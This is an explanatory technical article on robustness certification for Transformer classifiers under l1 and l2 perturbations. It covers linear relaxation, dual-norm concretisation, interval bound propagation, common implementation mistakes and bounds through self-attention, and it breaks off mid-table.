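# Certifying Transformer robustness under l1 and l2 perturbations, and the role of the dual norm

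## What an l1 or l2 robustness certificate for a Transformer guarantees

A Transformer is a neural network that uses an operation called attention to combine information from every part of the input, such as every word of a sentence. Most current language models are Transformers, and engineers also use them on images, speech and driving data. Like other neural networks, Transformers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the output. For example, replacing one word in a review with a synonym can change a classifier's verdict from "positive" to "negative". Testing can find such cases but cannot rule them out, because there are infinitely many ways to change a vector of real numbers slightly.

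A robustness certificate proves that no change of size epsilon (ε) or less to one particular input alters a trained model's prediction. The proof depends on how one measures the size of a change. Two common measures are the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, and the l2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length. Each has a dual norm, which gives the largest change in a linear function's output when the input changes by at most ε. A certificate does not show that the original prediction is correct, so researchers usually start from inputs that the model classifies correctly.

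### The classifier

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verification method for Transformers, and later work has largely kept its test bed of small sentiment classifiers. These label a Yelp review, or a sentence from a film review in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), as positive or negative. The paper's main models have one to three layers.

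The classifier first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each one. An attention layer multiplies every embedding by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The attention score between positions i and j is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j, divided by a fixed constant. Softmax exponentiates each score at position i and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The output at position i is the weighted average of all the values. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs with another learned matrix.

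Next, a feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It applies a linear map, then the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and then a second linear map. The model adds the input of each of these blocks back to its output and applies layer normalisation, which recentres and rescales the vector. After the last layer, the model typically keeps only the vector at the first position, and a final linear map turns it into one score per class. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

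Attention makes a Transformer harder to verify than a plain feed-forward network. An attention score multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and softmax divides one input-dependent quantity by another. Changing a single word also affects every position from the second attention layer on, as Huang, Wei and colleagues observe in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026).

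The certificates from Shi and colleagues and from *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) hold for Transformers trained without the division in layer normalisation. They do not carry over to an off-the-shelf model such as BERT, which keeps it. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the known range for an entry's distance from the mean includes zero, the linear lower bound on the squared distance is zero. With many such entries, the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes tiny and the bound on the quotient becomes huge. Removing the division is a sensible trade for research. On a one-layer Yelp model, it lowered Shi and colleagues' accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, from 91.7 to 91.5 per cent. The average l2 radius they could certify rose from about 0.1 per cent to 48 per cent of the distance to the nearest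 word that actually flips the label.

### The verification problem

Write x₀ for the original input and m(x) for the margin at an input x, meaning the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. The perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x₀ in the chosen norm. Verification asks for the smallest margin on that ball:

δ(ε) = min { m(x) : ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε }

Here p is 1, 2 or infinity, depending on the norm. If δ(ε) is positive, the correct class scores higher than its rival everywhere in the ball, so the prediction cannot change. With more than two classes, the minimum for each rival must be positive.

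No known method computes δ(ε) efficiently in general. The margin is not a convex function of the input, so a search that only moves downhill can miss the true minimum, and the problem is NP-hard even for a simple ReLU network without attention. Exact methods either encode the network as constraints for an integer-programming or logic solver, or split the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are active, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) handles a Transformer exactly, but only after replacing softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise linear function that also produces weights adding up to one. The inputs were short driving records for a lane-departure warning system, and the Transformers tended to be less robust than plain networks of similar size, despite generally higher accuracy. According to Huang and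 colleagues, exact methods still do not scale to Transformers of BERT's size as of 2026.

Practical verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on δ(ε). If the bound is positive, the true minimum is too, and the certificate holds. A verifier is sound when its bound never exceeds the true minimum, so it never declares an unsafe input safe. It can, however, fail to certify a safe input. If the true minimum margin is 0.3, a sound verifier that computes a bound of 0.1 certifies the input. A looser one that computes −0.2 reports a possible violation that does not exist, which Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, call a false alarm. Most of the research on Transformer verification tries to bring the bound closer to the true minimum without making the computation much slower.

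Papers usually compare verifiers by their certified radius, the largest ε at which the verifier succeeds, because a yes or no at one fixed ε gives only a coarse comparison. The radius is found by binary search. In the version Liu and colleagues describe, the search starts at ε = 0.01 and doubles ε until verification fails, so the radius lies between the last success and the first failure. The search then tests the midpoint of this interval, keeps the half with a success at its lower end and a failure at its upper end, and repeats this a fixed number of times. It returns the lower end, where verification succeeded, so the result is sound even if stopping early makes it less precise.

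Huang and colleagues needed about 15 queries for each perturbed word. On three-layer models, a query took up to 21 seconds with the bounds of Shi and colleagues and up to 100 seconds with Huang and colleagues' tighter bounds, so one word in one sentence could take about 25 minutes with the tighter bounds.

The certified radius cannot exceed the true robust radius, which is the distance from the input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. The 2022 survey *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* distinguishes certified radii from quick estimates of the true radius, such as the CLEVER score. An estimate may be closer to the true radius than the certified one is, but it isn't a guarantee because it can also be too large.

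### Three norms and their balls

The l1 norm of a change to a vector is the sum of the absolute changes to its coordinates. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. A change of 0.3 in one coordinate and −0.4 in another has l1 norm 0.7, l2 norm 0.5 and l-infinity norm 0.4.

In two dimensions, the l1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, the l2 ball is a disc and the l-infinity ball is a square. At a corner of the l1 ball, the whole of ε goes into one coordinate, and changing the other coordinate means changing the first by less. The l2 ball allows changes of the same Euclidean length in every direction. At a corner of the l-infinity ball, every coordinate changes by ε, so a change can be small in each coordinate and still large overall.

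For the same ε, the l1 ball lies inside the l2 ball, which lies inside the l-infinity ball. The first inclusion holds because the square of the l1 norm equals the sum of the squared changes plus cross terms that are never negative, so the l1 norm is at least as large as the l2 norm. The second holds because the square of the largest change is one of the terms in the sum of squares, so the l2 norm is at least as large as the l-infinity norm. A model that is robust on one ball is also robust on any ball inside it, so the true robust radius in l1 is at least the true radius in l2, which is at least the true radius in l-infinity. An l-infinity certificate at some ε is therefore also an l1 and an l2 certificate at that ε.

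An l-infinity certificate also guarantees robustness within the l1 and l2 balls of the same radius, but that radius is usually a poor lower bound on the true l1 or l2 radius. With 256 coordinates, a corner of the l-infinity ball of radius 0.01 has l2 norm 0.16 and l1 norm 2.56. For d coordinates, the true l2 radius is between 1 and √d times the true l-infinity radius, and the true l1 radius is between 1 and d times it, so the factors can reach 16 and 256 when d is 256. A verifier that enclosed an l2 ball in a box would still be sound, but it would have to cover corners 16 times further out than any change the l2 ball permits. Methods made for l1 and l2 are meant to avoid covering these extra points. Because the norms measure the size of a change differently, an l1 radius larger than the l-infinity radius does not show that a model resists l1 changes better.

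### What the ball contains

For an image classifier, the perturbed vector is the list of pixel values. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) stress in *NLP Verification* that every point in the ball is then itself an image. A certificate therefore covers exactly the kind of input an attacker could submit.

Verifiers for text usually perturb embeddings rather than words. They choose one position in the sentence, let its embedding range over a ball and hold the others fixed. When they perturb several positions, each word gets its own ball of radius ε, so with t perturbed words the total change can reach tε in l1 and √t ε in l2. Shi and colleagues perturbed one or two words at a time, and Zhang and colleagues certified three or more. Huang and colleagues left out experiments with more than three because, they argued, the radii become too small for a meaningful comparison of methods.

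An embedding table has finitely many rows, so nearly every vector in such a ball corresponds to no word. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. It makes the certificate stricter than necessary, because the proof must cover vectors that no text can produce. The certificate can also guarantee almost nothing about real text if the ball is too small to contain any other word's embedding. In their experiments, smaller balls were easier to verify but contained fewer unseen sentences with the same meaning. Shapes fitted around the embeddings of actual rephrasings did better than balls on both measures. Those experiments used whole-sentence embeddings and a small feed-forward classifier, so the figures do not transfer to word-level balls in a Transformer, but the underlying geometry does.

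Sentences that are close in embedding space may not be close in meaning either. Casadio and colleagues describe a chatbot that has to recognise when a user is asking whether it is human. A language model rephrased one such question as a question about enjoying conversation. If the embedding of the rephrased sentence lies inside the certified region, the certificate proves that the classifier will wrongly treat it as asking whether the chatbot is human.

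For text, an l1 or l2 certificate guarantees that replacing the perturbed word cannot change the prediction if the substitute's embedding lies within the certified radius of the original embedding. If the substitute lies farther away, the certificate does not establish whether the prediction would change.

Running the classifier with every vocabulary word at a single position fully checks substitutions there, without a verifier. Shi and colleagues did this to find the nearest word that flips the label, and used its distance as an upper limit on the true radius. But the number of combinations is the vocabulary size raised to the number of positions, so the method is already impractical for two positions. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) treated synonyms as a separate problem and certified long sentences in which each word may become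 any of its synonyms. Enumeration would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

Embedding balls cover only word substitutions. Inserting or deleting a word changes the number of vectors, so the edited input lies outside any ball around the original fixed-length input. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) criticizes the embedding-ball work for this and for missing word swaps.

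### Linear relaxation and intermediate bounds

Most of these verifiers obtain their lower bound by linear relaxation. They bound each nonlinear function between a lower and an upper straight line over the range that its input can take. For ReLU on inputs from −1 to 3, the upper line can be 0.75(x + 1), which passes through both endpoints of the curve, and the lower line can be x. For the exponential in softmax, the upper line passes through the endpoints and the lower line is a tangent. Substituting these bounds into one another, layer by layer, gives a linear function of the input embeddings that never exceeds the true margin on the ball. The minimum of a linear function over an l1 or l2 ball has an exact formula, and if that minimum is positive, the prediction is certified.

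The lines are valid only over the range for which the verifier drew them, so it needs a range for every hidden value before it can relax the next operation. The verifier computes these ranges, called intermediate bounds, from the first layer to the last. For each one, it bounds the hidden value by linear functions of the input and finds their extremes over the perturbation ball, as it does for the final margin. The choice of norm therefore affects every layer. Narrower ranges give tighter lines. At zero, the upper line for ReLU sits 0.75 above the function when the range is −1 to 3, but only 0.075 above it when the range is −0.1 to 0.3. If the range does not cross zero, there is no error. Loose lines in one layer produce wider ranges in the next, which is a large part of why certified radii fall steeply as Shi and colleagues add layers to their Yelp models, while the distance to the nearest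 label-flipping word hardly changes.

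## Turning a linear bound into a number with the dual norm

Linear relaxation gives the verifier a function w·x + b that never exceeds the margin on the perturbation ball, where w has one coefficient for each input coordinate and b is a constant. The verifier then computes the function's minimum on the ball. Researchers call this step concretisation, whether the bound is on the margin or on a hidden value.

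### The formula and its proof

Write the perturbed input as x₀ + δ, where the change δ has lp norm at most ε. Then w·x + b equals w·x₀ + b plus w·δ, and only w·δ depends on the change. With ‖w‖q for the lq norm of w, the extremes on the ball are:

smallest value = w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖q

largest value = w·x₀ + b + ε‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For an l1 ball, q is infinite and ‖w‖q is the largest absolute coefficient. For an l2 ball, q is 2 and ‖w‖q is the Euclidean length of w. For an l-infinity ball, q is 1 and ‖w‖q is the sum of the absolute coefficients.

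*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), which introduced the CROWN verifier that Shi and colleagues adapted to Transformers, starts from the definition of a dual norm. The dual norm of w is the largest value of w·y over all y with norm at most 1. If a perturbation δ has norm at most ε, then y = δ/ε has norm at most 1 and w·δ = ε(w·y), so the largest value of w·δ is ε times the dual norm of w.

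We still need to show that the lq norm is the dual of the lp norm. Hölder's inequality gives half of this: |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖q times ‖δ‖ₚ. For l1, |w·δ| is at most the sum of the products |wᵢ||δᵢ|. Replacing every |wᵢ| with the largest one cannot decrease that sum, and gives the largest |wᵢ| times the l1 norm of δ. The l-infinity case follows from the same argument with w and δ exchanged. For l2, w·δ is the product of the lengths of w and δ and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and the absolute value of a cosine is at most 1.

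The condition 1/p + 1/q = 1 comes from the proof of the general case. If both vectors are scaled so that ‖w‖q and ‖δ‖ₚ equal 1, Young's inequality bounds each product |wᵢ||δᵢ| by |δᵢ|^p/p + |wᵢ|^q/q. Summing over all coordinates bounds the total by 1/p + 1/q, which is 1.

Hölder's inequality is enough to prove that the formula is sound. Proving that it is exact also requires a perturbation inside the ball that attains the bound. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives these perturbations for all three norms. The table shows them with the sign reversed, because a verifier minimizes the margin, and applies them to w = (3, −4) with a margin of 1 at x₀. The radius is the ε at which the bound reaches zero, equal to the margin divided by the dual norm of w.

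| Ball | Worst change | Dual norm of (3, −4) | Radius | Worst change at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | All of ε in the coordinate with the largest absolute coefficient, against its sign | 4 | 1/4 | (0, 0.25) |
| l2 | A step of length ε in the direction of −w | 5 | 1/5 | (−0.12, 0.16) |
| l-infinity | ε in every coordinate, against the sign of its coefficient | 7 | 1/7 | (−1/7, 1/7) |

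Each change in the last column lowers 3x₁ − 4x₂ by exactly 1, so no sound method can certify a larger radius from the same linear bound. If the certified radius is smaller than the true one, the gap comes from the relaxations that produced w and b.

Croce and Hein wanted these changes for an attack, which searches for an input that flips the prediction. An attack on an image classifier sets w to the gradient of the loss at the current point, takes a short step in the worst direction and repeats, because the gradient describes the model only near that point. A verifier's linear bound, given by w and b, holds on the whole ball, so the verifier needs to do this calculation only once. But the worst change it finds may not fool the model, because the bound can be well below the model's margin at that input.

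A verifier should subtract the rival's score from the correct class's score before it converts its linear bounds into numbers. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) does so by replacing the last layer's weight matrix with the difference between the two classes' rows. Suppose the correct class scores 5x₁ + x₂ and its rival 4x₁ + x₂. The margin is x₁, and an l1 change of size ε can lower it by at most ε. Bounding the scores separately would allow the first to fall by 5ε and the second to rise by 4ε, so the margin would appear to fall by up to 9ε.

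### Why the norm matters before the last layer

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) uses the concretised ranges of hidden values to decide which neurons are stable, meaning their input range does not cross zero.

Suppose a hidden value equals 0.3 at x₀, both its linear bounds have coefficients (3, −4), and ε is 0.07. On the l1 ball, the value ranges from 0.02 to 0.58, so the ReLU is stable. On the l2 ball, it ranges from −0.05 to 0.65, and the upper line lies about 0.05 above the ReLU at zero. On the l-infinity ball, it ranges from −0.19 to 0.79, and the gap at zero is about 0.15. The three norms therefore give different linear bounds for the next layer, even though the weights and ε are the same.

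### Dense and sparse coefficients

The radii in the two-coefficient example are fairly close together, but in higher dimensions they can be far apart. If w has 256 coefficients, all equal to c, the dual norm of w is c for l1 perturbations, 16c for l2 and 256c for l-infinity, so the radii are in the ratio 256 to 16 to 1. An l-infinity perturbation can change all 256 coordinates by the full radius, whereas an l1 perturbation has to divide its radius among the coordinates it changes, so spreading it over more of them does not increase its effect.

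If only one coefficient is nonzero, all three dual norms equal its absolute value, so the three radii are equal. In general, the l1 radius divided by the l-infinity radius is the sum of the absolute coefficients divided by the largest one. This ratio is roughly the number of coordinates that have a substantial effect on the bound, so dense coefficient vectors give much larger radii in l1 and l2 than in l-infinity.

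For their one-layer Yelp model, whose hidden vectors have 256 entries, Shi and colleagues report average radii of 1.809 in l1, 0.483 in l2 and 0.043 in l-infinity. These radii are in a ratio of about 42 to 11 to 1, which suggests that the coefficients in w are fairly dense. This is only a rough indication, because the verifier computes different relaxations for each norm and therefore a different w.

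### Several perturbed words

When one word is perturbed, only the coefficients for that word's embedding enter the dual norm. The other embeddings are fixed, so their terms are part of the bound's constant. When several words are perturbed, the result depends on whether they share one norm ball or each have their own.

With the separate balls that Shi and colleagues use, changing one word leaves the allowance for the others untouched. Split w into pieces w₁, w₂ and so on, one for each of the t perturbed words. The verifier can minimise each piece independently, and the total fall is ε times the sum of the dual norms:

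separate balls: ε(‖w₁‖q + ‖w₂‖q + … + ‖wₜ‖q)

A joint ball instead limits the norm of all the changes taken together. The words compete for one allowance, and the fall is ε times the dual norm of the concatenated vector:

joint ball: ε‖(w₁, w₂, …, wₜ)‖q

Joint balls are the natural choice for images because ε normally limits the change to the whole image, even though a vision Transformer cuts the image into patches and treats each patch as a token.

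Suppose two words both have the coefficients (3, −4). In l1, a separate ball for each word gives 4 + 4 = 8, while a joint ball gives 4, because the worst joint change puts the whole perturbation into one coordinate of one word. In l2, separate balls give 10 and the joint ball gives about 7.1. In l-infinity, both give 14, since the limit on each coordinate is the same whether or not the coordinates are grouped into words.

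For t words, the sum is at most t times the joint value in l1 and at most √t times in l2, with equality when all the pieces have equal dual norms. The two formulas agree if only one word has nonzero coefficients.

The two-word experiments of Shi and colleagues fit the formula for separate balls. Across their six models, the average l2 radius for two perturbed words was between 47 and 60 per cent of the radius for one. For two equally influential words and a fixed linear bound, the ratio would be 50 per cent with separate balls and 71 per cent with a joint ball. The comparison is loose because the two-word tests used shorter sentences and perturbing a second word also widens the intermediate ranges.

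Zhang and colleagues describe tokens perturbed in balls around their own embeddings, but their printed formula has a single dual norm instead of a sum with one for each perturbed token. Read literally, with one coefficient vector for the whole input, the formula fits one perturbed word or a joint ball, but it would understate the possible change for several separate l1 or l2 balls. Their code may well compute the sum, but anyone reimplementing the method from the paper should use the explicit version from Shi and colleagues.

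### Images clipped to a box

Pixel values, unlike embeddings, have natural limits. After the usual scaling, each must lie between 0 and 1, so only the part of the ball within those limits contains possible images. The dual norm formula minimises over the whole ball, so its minimum can be lower than the minimum over possible images, but never higher. The certificate therefore stays sound, but it may be looser than necessary.

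For l-infinity, the exact minimum is simple to compute because the clipped ball is itself a box, with a separate interval for each pixel. A lemma in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives the smallest value of w·x over any such box as its value at the centre minus the sum of each |wᵢ| times half the width of that pixel's interval. With ε = 8/255, a pixel at 0.01 can range from 0 to about 0.041, so its interval has a half-width of about 0.021 instead of 0.031, and its centre moves from 0.01 to about 0.021.

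For l1, Croce and Hein prove that a greedy procedure gives the exact optimum. In the form a verifier needs, it runs as follows:

1. Find the room each pixel has to move in the harmful direction. A pixel with a positive coefficient can fall by xᵢ, and one with a negative coefficient can rise by 1 − xᵢ.
2. Sort the pixels by absolute coefficient, largest first.
3. Move the first pixel to its limit, then the next, and so on until the total change reaches ε. The last pixel usually moves only part of the way.

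The procedure is optimal because it assigns each unit of change to the pixel where it lowers the margin most, among those that can still change. Any other allocation could move some of its change to a pixel with an equal or larger coefficient, which would lower the margin at least as much.

Suppose again that w = (3, −4), with margin 1 at the image (0.5, 0.9). The dual norm formula gives a radius of 0.25, which corresponds to a perturbation that raises the second pixel to 1.15. The box limits that pixel to 1, so it can rise by only 0.1, which lowers the margin by 0.4. The first pixel must fall by 0.2 to remove the remaining 0.6. The exact radius is therefore 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

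Clipping matters most for l1 because the radii in use are so large. Croce and Hein use an l1 radius of 12, compared with standard values of 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l-infinity. Without clipping, the worst l1 change would move one colour value by 12, although the whole scale has length 1. If every value must stay on the scale, a change of size 12 must involve at least 12 values. They calculate that, for randomly chosen images and a reasonable range of ε, the worst change alters more than 2ε values on average, which is more than 24 here.

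How much the unclipped formula overestimates the largest possible fall depends on w. If one coefficient is c and the rest are zero, the formula gives 12c, but the true maximum is c. If all the coefficients have the same absolute value, the formula is exact as long as the pixels together have room for a total change of 12, because it doesn't matter which pixels change.

A verifier that ignores the box underestimates l1 robustness, but researchers who relied on earlier l1 attacks overestimated it. Croce and Hein show that these attacks, which handled the box only approximately, could not reach parts of the allowed set.

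For l2, the change that gives the exact minimum follows −w, except that any colour value reaching 0 or 1 stays there while the others move further, until the total length is ε. With 3,072 colour values and dense coefficients, a step of length 0.5 moves each value by about 0.009, so few reach a limit.

### What interval bounds lose

The formula uses the bound's coefficients on the input, which interval bound propagation (IBP) does not keep. IBP stores a lower and an upper bound for each hidden value and computes the next layer's bounds from those. In its simplest form, it starts by replacing the perturbation ball with a box.

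The smallest box around any lp ball of radius ε is the l-infinity ball of the same radius, because every lp ball contains the points that move one coordinate by ε and leave the others unchanged. IBP replaces the lp ball with this box, so the rest of its computation does not depend on p.

The results of Shi and colleagues show this. For each of their six models, the IBP radii are the same in l1, l2 and l-infinity to the two digits printed. On Yelp, the average radius in all three norms is 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ for the one-layer model and 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the three-layer model.

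| One-layer Yelp model, average radius | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.00031 | 0.00031 | 0.00031 |
| Linear bounds of Shi and colleagues | 1.809 | 0.483 | 0.043 |
| Linear radius divided by IBP radius | about 5,800 | about 1,600 | about 140 |

In the l-infinity column, IBP's initial box is exactly the perturbation set, so it loses no precision. The factor of 140 comes from later steps, where IBP treats hidden values as independent although they all depend on the same embedding. The gap is a further 11 times larger in l2 and a further 42 times larger in l1. These extra factors are roughly the precision lost by replacing the l2 or l1 ball with a box.

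An IBP implementation can recover part of this if the first operation is a linear layer. Each output of that layer is an exact linear function of the input, so the dual norm formula gives its exact range on an l1 or l2 ball. The implementation can apply the formula there and switch to ordinary intervals afterwards. For an output with 256 equal coefficients c, the range extends cε either side of the centre in l1 and 16cε in l2, whereas the box gives 256cε. If Shi and colleagues' baseline had done this for the query, key and value matrices, the radii would almost certainly have differed between norms. They were identical, which suggests that the baseline used a box around the embedding.

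Even with the dual norm in its first layer, IBP loses the l1 or l2 constraint after that layer. The layer's outputs cannot all reach their extremes at once, but the next interval step assumes that they can. Suppose the first layer copies 256 inputs and the second adds them up. On an l1 ball of radius ε, the sum can change by at most ε. IBP correctly bounds the change in each copy by ±ε, but then bounds the change in the sum by ±256ε. A linear verifier composes the two layers first, obtains 256 coefficients equal to 1, and takes the dual norm once, which gives ±ε.

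### How released code applies the formula

*bound_layers.py*, a file of verifier code on GitHub, has routines for both linear bounds and interval bound propagation (IBP). The linear-bound routine multiplies the coefficients by x₀ and adds or subtracts ε times the dual norm of each row. When p is finite, the IBP routine for a linear layer does the same with the layer's own weights, then passes "infinity" to the next layer as the norm, so the code uses ordinary intervals from there on. Huan Zhang's *bound_interval.py* (2019) has the same rule for finite p, with one dual norm for each row of the weight matrix.

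The current library auto_LiRPA separates the perturbation set from the network, so a user can change the norm without changing how bounds pass through the network. According to auto_LiRPA's *API Usage*, each type of perturbation has its own concretisation method, which takes the original input, the coefficient matrix and a sign (−1 for a lower bound, +1 for an upper bound). The library has one class for lp balls with p ≥ 1, another for changes to a limited number of coordinates, and a third for synonym substitutions.

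The choice of method in auto_LiRPA affects how much the verifier uses the norm. CROWN mode computes linear bounds for the hidden values as well as the output, so every intermediate range depends on the dual norm. CROWN-IBP mode takes the intermediate ranges from IBP and uses linear bounds only for the final output. The last concretisation still uses the right dual norm, but its coefficients come from relaxations that are looser because they were built on IBP ranges.

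The documentation does not specify whether the IBP mode applies the dual norm in a first linear layer. A user can check by testing a single output with 256 weights, all equal to 1. If the library uses the dual norm, the output range extends ε, 16ε and 256ε on either side of its centre for l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbations of radius ε, respectively. If the library first encloses the input region in a box, the range extends 256ε on either side for all three norms.

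Several shortcuts in the older code affect tightness:

- In *bound_layers.py*, the IBP routine for convolutions, which apply one small set of weights across an image, uses the l2 norm of those weights for every finite p. That is exact for l2 when no edge of the image interferes. For l1, the correct value is the largest absolute weight, so the bound is sound but up to √27, or about 5.2, times too wide for a 3-by-3 window over three colours. For a finite p above 2, the l2 norm is too small and the bound would be unsound. A comment in the code labels the branch as l2, which is presumably all that its programmers had in mind.
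- The linear-bound routine in the same file uses pixel limits only for l-infinity. Its l1 and l2 bounds ignore the box.
- Zhang rounds q down to a whole number. For p = 3, the correct q is 1.5 and the code uses 1. The lq norm grows as q shrinks, so rounding down widens the range and keeps it sound. Rounding up would not. The cases p = 1 and p = 2 come out right.

### Common mistakes and how to find them

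Because the formula is exact, a programmer can test code that implements it by adding the worst change for the chosen norm to x₀ and evaluating w·x + b there. The value must equal the concretised lower bound, apart from rounding. If the code's bound is below this value, it is needlessly loose, and if it is above, it is unsound.

| Mistake | Effect | A test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Using the exponent p where q belongs | Radius too small in l1, unsound in l-infinity, no effect in l2 | For (3, −4) and margin 1, the radii are 1/7 in l1 and 1/4 in l-infinity, the wrong way round |
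| One dual norm for all words, with separate balls | Unsound in l1 and l2, no effect in l-infinity | Add a second word with the same coefficients and keep the margin fixed: the l1 radius should halve but stays the same |
| A sum of dual norms, with a joint ball | Sound, but too small in l1 and l2 | In the same test, the l1 radius should stay the same but halves |
| Norms of columns instead of rows | Often unsound | In a layer with rows (3, −4) and (0, 0), the l2 half-widths should be 5ε and 0 but come out as 3ε and 4ε |
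| Wrong sign before the dual norm | Unsound | The lower bound rises as ε grows |

Testing only l2 won't reveal the mistake of using p instead of q, because l2 is its own dual. Testing only l-infinity, or only one perturbed word, won't reveal the mistake of applying a single dual norm across separate balls. Tests therefore need to include at least l1 and two perturbed words. The formula for q, 1/(1 − 1/p), divides by zero at p = 1, so code must treat l1 separately or rely on arithmetic that returns infinity. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.perturbation_models* avoids the calculation by storing the three pairs in a table. The table has no dual for l0, which counts changed coordinates and is not a true norm.

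Substitution does not catch a mistake in the units of ε. Image pipelines often subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation s before passing the image to the network. According to a comment in *bound_layers.py*, its programmers still had to work out whether ε refers to the original or the normalised data. If s is 0.25, a normalised radius of 0.4 is 0.1 on the original scale, so reporting 0.4 as the original radius overstates the certificate fourfold. When s differs between colours, no single conversion factor works for every direction. The verifier should then divide each coefficient by the s for its colour before taking the dual norm, which gives a radius in original pixel units. One can check the conversion by moving the normalisation into the network's first layer, which should leave the radius unchanged.

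Another mistake is to always treat the margin divided by the dual norm as a certified radius. This is correct for a linear model, but in a Transformer, w and b depend on intermediate bounds computed for a particular ε, so the linear bound is guaranteed only within that ε-ball. Suppose a verifier uses ε = 0.1 and finds a bound of 1 at x₀ and a dual norm of 5. The quotient is 0.2, but the proof covers only perturbations up to 0.1. With a dual norm of 20, the quotient would be 0.05, which is a valid radius because it lies inside the ball. If code reports the larger quotient, the error shows when the verifier fails at the reported radius. A binary search avoids the problem by recomputing all the relaxations for every ε it tries.

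## Carrying linear bounds through self-attention

The dual norm formula requires a linear bound. To build one for an attention layer, a verifier has to carry bounds through two rounds of multiplication and a softmax, and every factor in the multiplications may depend on the perturbed words. Shi and colleagues do this with a method that passes bounds both backward and forward through the network. Zhang and colleagues, who use the method as their baseline, call it CROWN-BaF after these two directions.

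### Queries, keys and values

CROWN-BaF bounds every entry of every query, key and value above and below by linear functions of the perturbed embeddings. In the first layer the two bounds are equal, because each query, key and value is a matrix times an embedding, and layer normalisation without its division is also linear. In later layers the bounds differ because of earlier relaxations.

The verifier then concretises both functions with the dual norm formula, which gives a range for each entry. These ranges determine how the verifier relaxes the next operation, a multiplication.

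### Two planes around each product

An attention score is a sum of products, each of one query entry and one key entry. Let q be the query entry, with range q₋ to q₊, and k the key entry, with range k₋ to k₊. Above the rectangle of pairs (q, k), the product qk forms a curved surface. CROWN-BaF encloses it between two planes:

lower plane = k₋q + q₋k − q₋k₋

upper plane = k₊q + q₋k − q₋k₊

The product minus the lower plane is (q − q₋)(k − k₋), and the upper plane minus the product is (q − q₋)(k₊ − k). Neither can be negative while q and k stay within their ranges, so both bounds hold. Each gap is largest at one corner of the rectangle, where it equals (q₊ − q₋)(k₊ − k₋), and its average over the rectangle is a quarter of that.

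Shi and colleagues prove that no other plane leaves less volume between itself and the surface. The proof is short because the difference between the product and a plane always has its minimum at a corner, so they need to check only four points. The optimum is not unique, since for the upper bound the plane k₋q + q₊k − q₊k₋ leaves the same volume. They use the first of the two. Developers of later verifiers reconsider that choice, though in 2026 Liu and colleagues still start from linear bounds on the query-key product.

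Explicit formulas for the planes make verification faster. An earlier verifier for recurrent networks searched for its planes by gradient descent, which would be very slow here because self-attention involves so many products. With 32 tokens and 256 query entries per token, split across the heads, a single layer has 262,144 query-key products and about as many products of attention weights and values.

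The dual norm determines how far these planes are from the product. Suppose q and k are exact linear functions of the input with coefficient vectors a and b, and write ‖a‖* for the dual norm of a. The ranges have widths 2ε‖a‖* and 2ε‖b‖*, so:

largest gap = 4ε²‖a‖*‖b‖*

If a and b each have 256 coefficients equal to c, this is 4ε²c² on an l1 ball. With the same ε, it is 256 times larger on an l2 ball and 65,536 times larger on an l-infinity ball. For a single linear function the factors would be 16 and 256, and a product squares them. The norm enters again later, when the verifier concretises the final margin.

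If one factor of a product is constant, its range has width zero and the bounding planes equal the product. With one perturbed word, this holds for every first-layer attention score except that word's score with itself, because only its query and key can vary. After the first attention layer, every position depends on the perturbed word, so every query-key product can contribute an error. This is probably one reason certified radii drop so much when a second layer is added.

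The verifier bounds a whole score by adding up the planes for its products and replacing q and k with their own linear bounds. For an upper bound on the score, it uses q's upper bound where the plane's coefficient of q is positive and q's lower bound where the coefficient is negative, and does the same for k. The result is again a pair of linear functions of the perturbed embeddings, which the verifier can use in the next concretisation.

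### One product in three norms

In a two-dimensional example, the input is (1, 1), ε = 0.1, q = x₁ + x₂ and k = x₁ − x₂ + 2, so q and k both equal 2 at the original input. If the two coordinates change by δ₁ and δ₂, the product qk becomes (2 + δ₁)² − δ₂². Its true maximum is 2.1² = 4.41 in every norm, because the change δ₁ = 0.1, δ₂ = 0 lies in all three balls and none of them allows a larger δ₁.

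The verifier first needs ranges for q and k. Their coefficient vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), have the same dual norm, which is 1 for l1 perturbations, √2 for l2 and 2 for l-infinity. Both q and k therefore range over 2 ± 0.1, 2 ± 0.141 or 2 ± 0.2. Interval bound propagation would multiply the upper ends, giving upper bounds of 4.41, 4.586 and 4.84 on the product.

For l1, the upper plane is 2.1q + 1.9k − 3.99. Substituting the definitions of q and k turns this into 4x₁ + 0.2x₂ − 0.19, which equals 4.01 at (1, 1). The dual norm of (4, 0.2) is 4, so the maximum on the ball is 4.01 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.41. The same steps give the other two columns of the table.

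| Step | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
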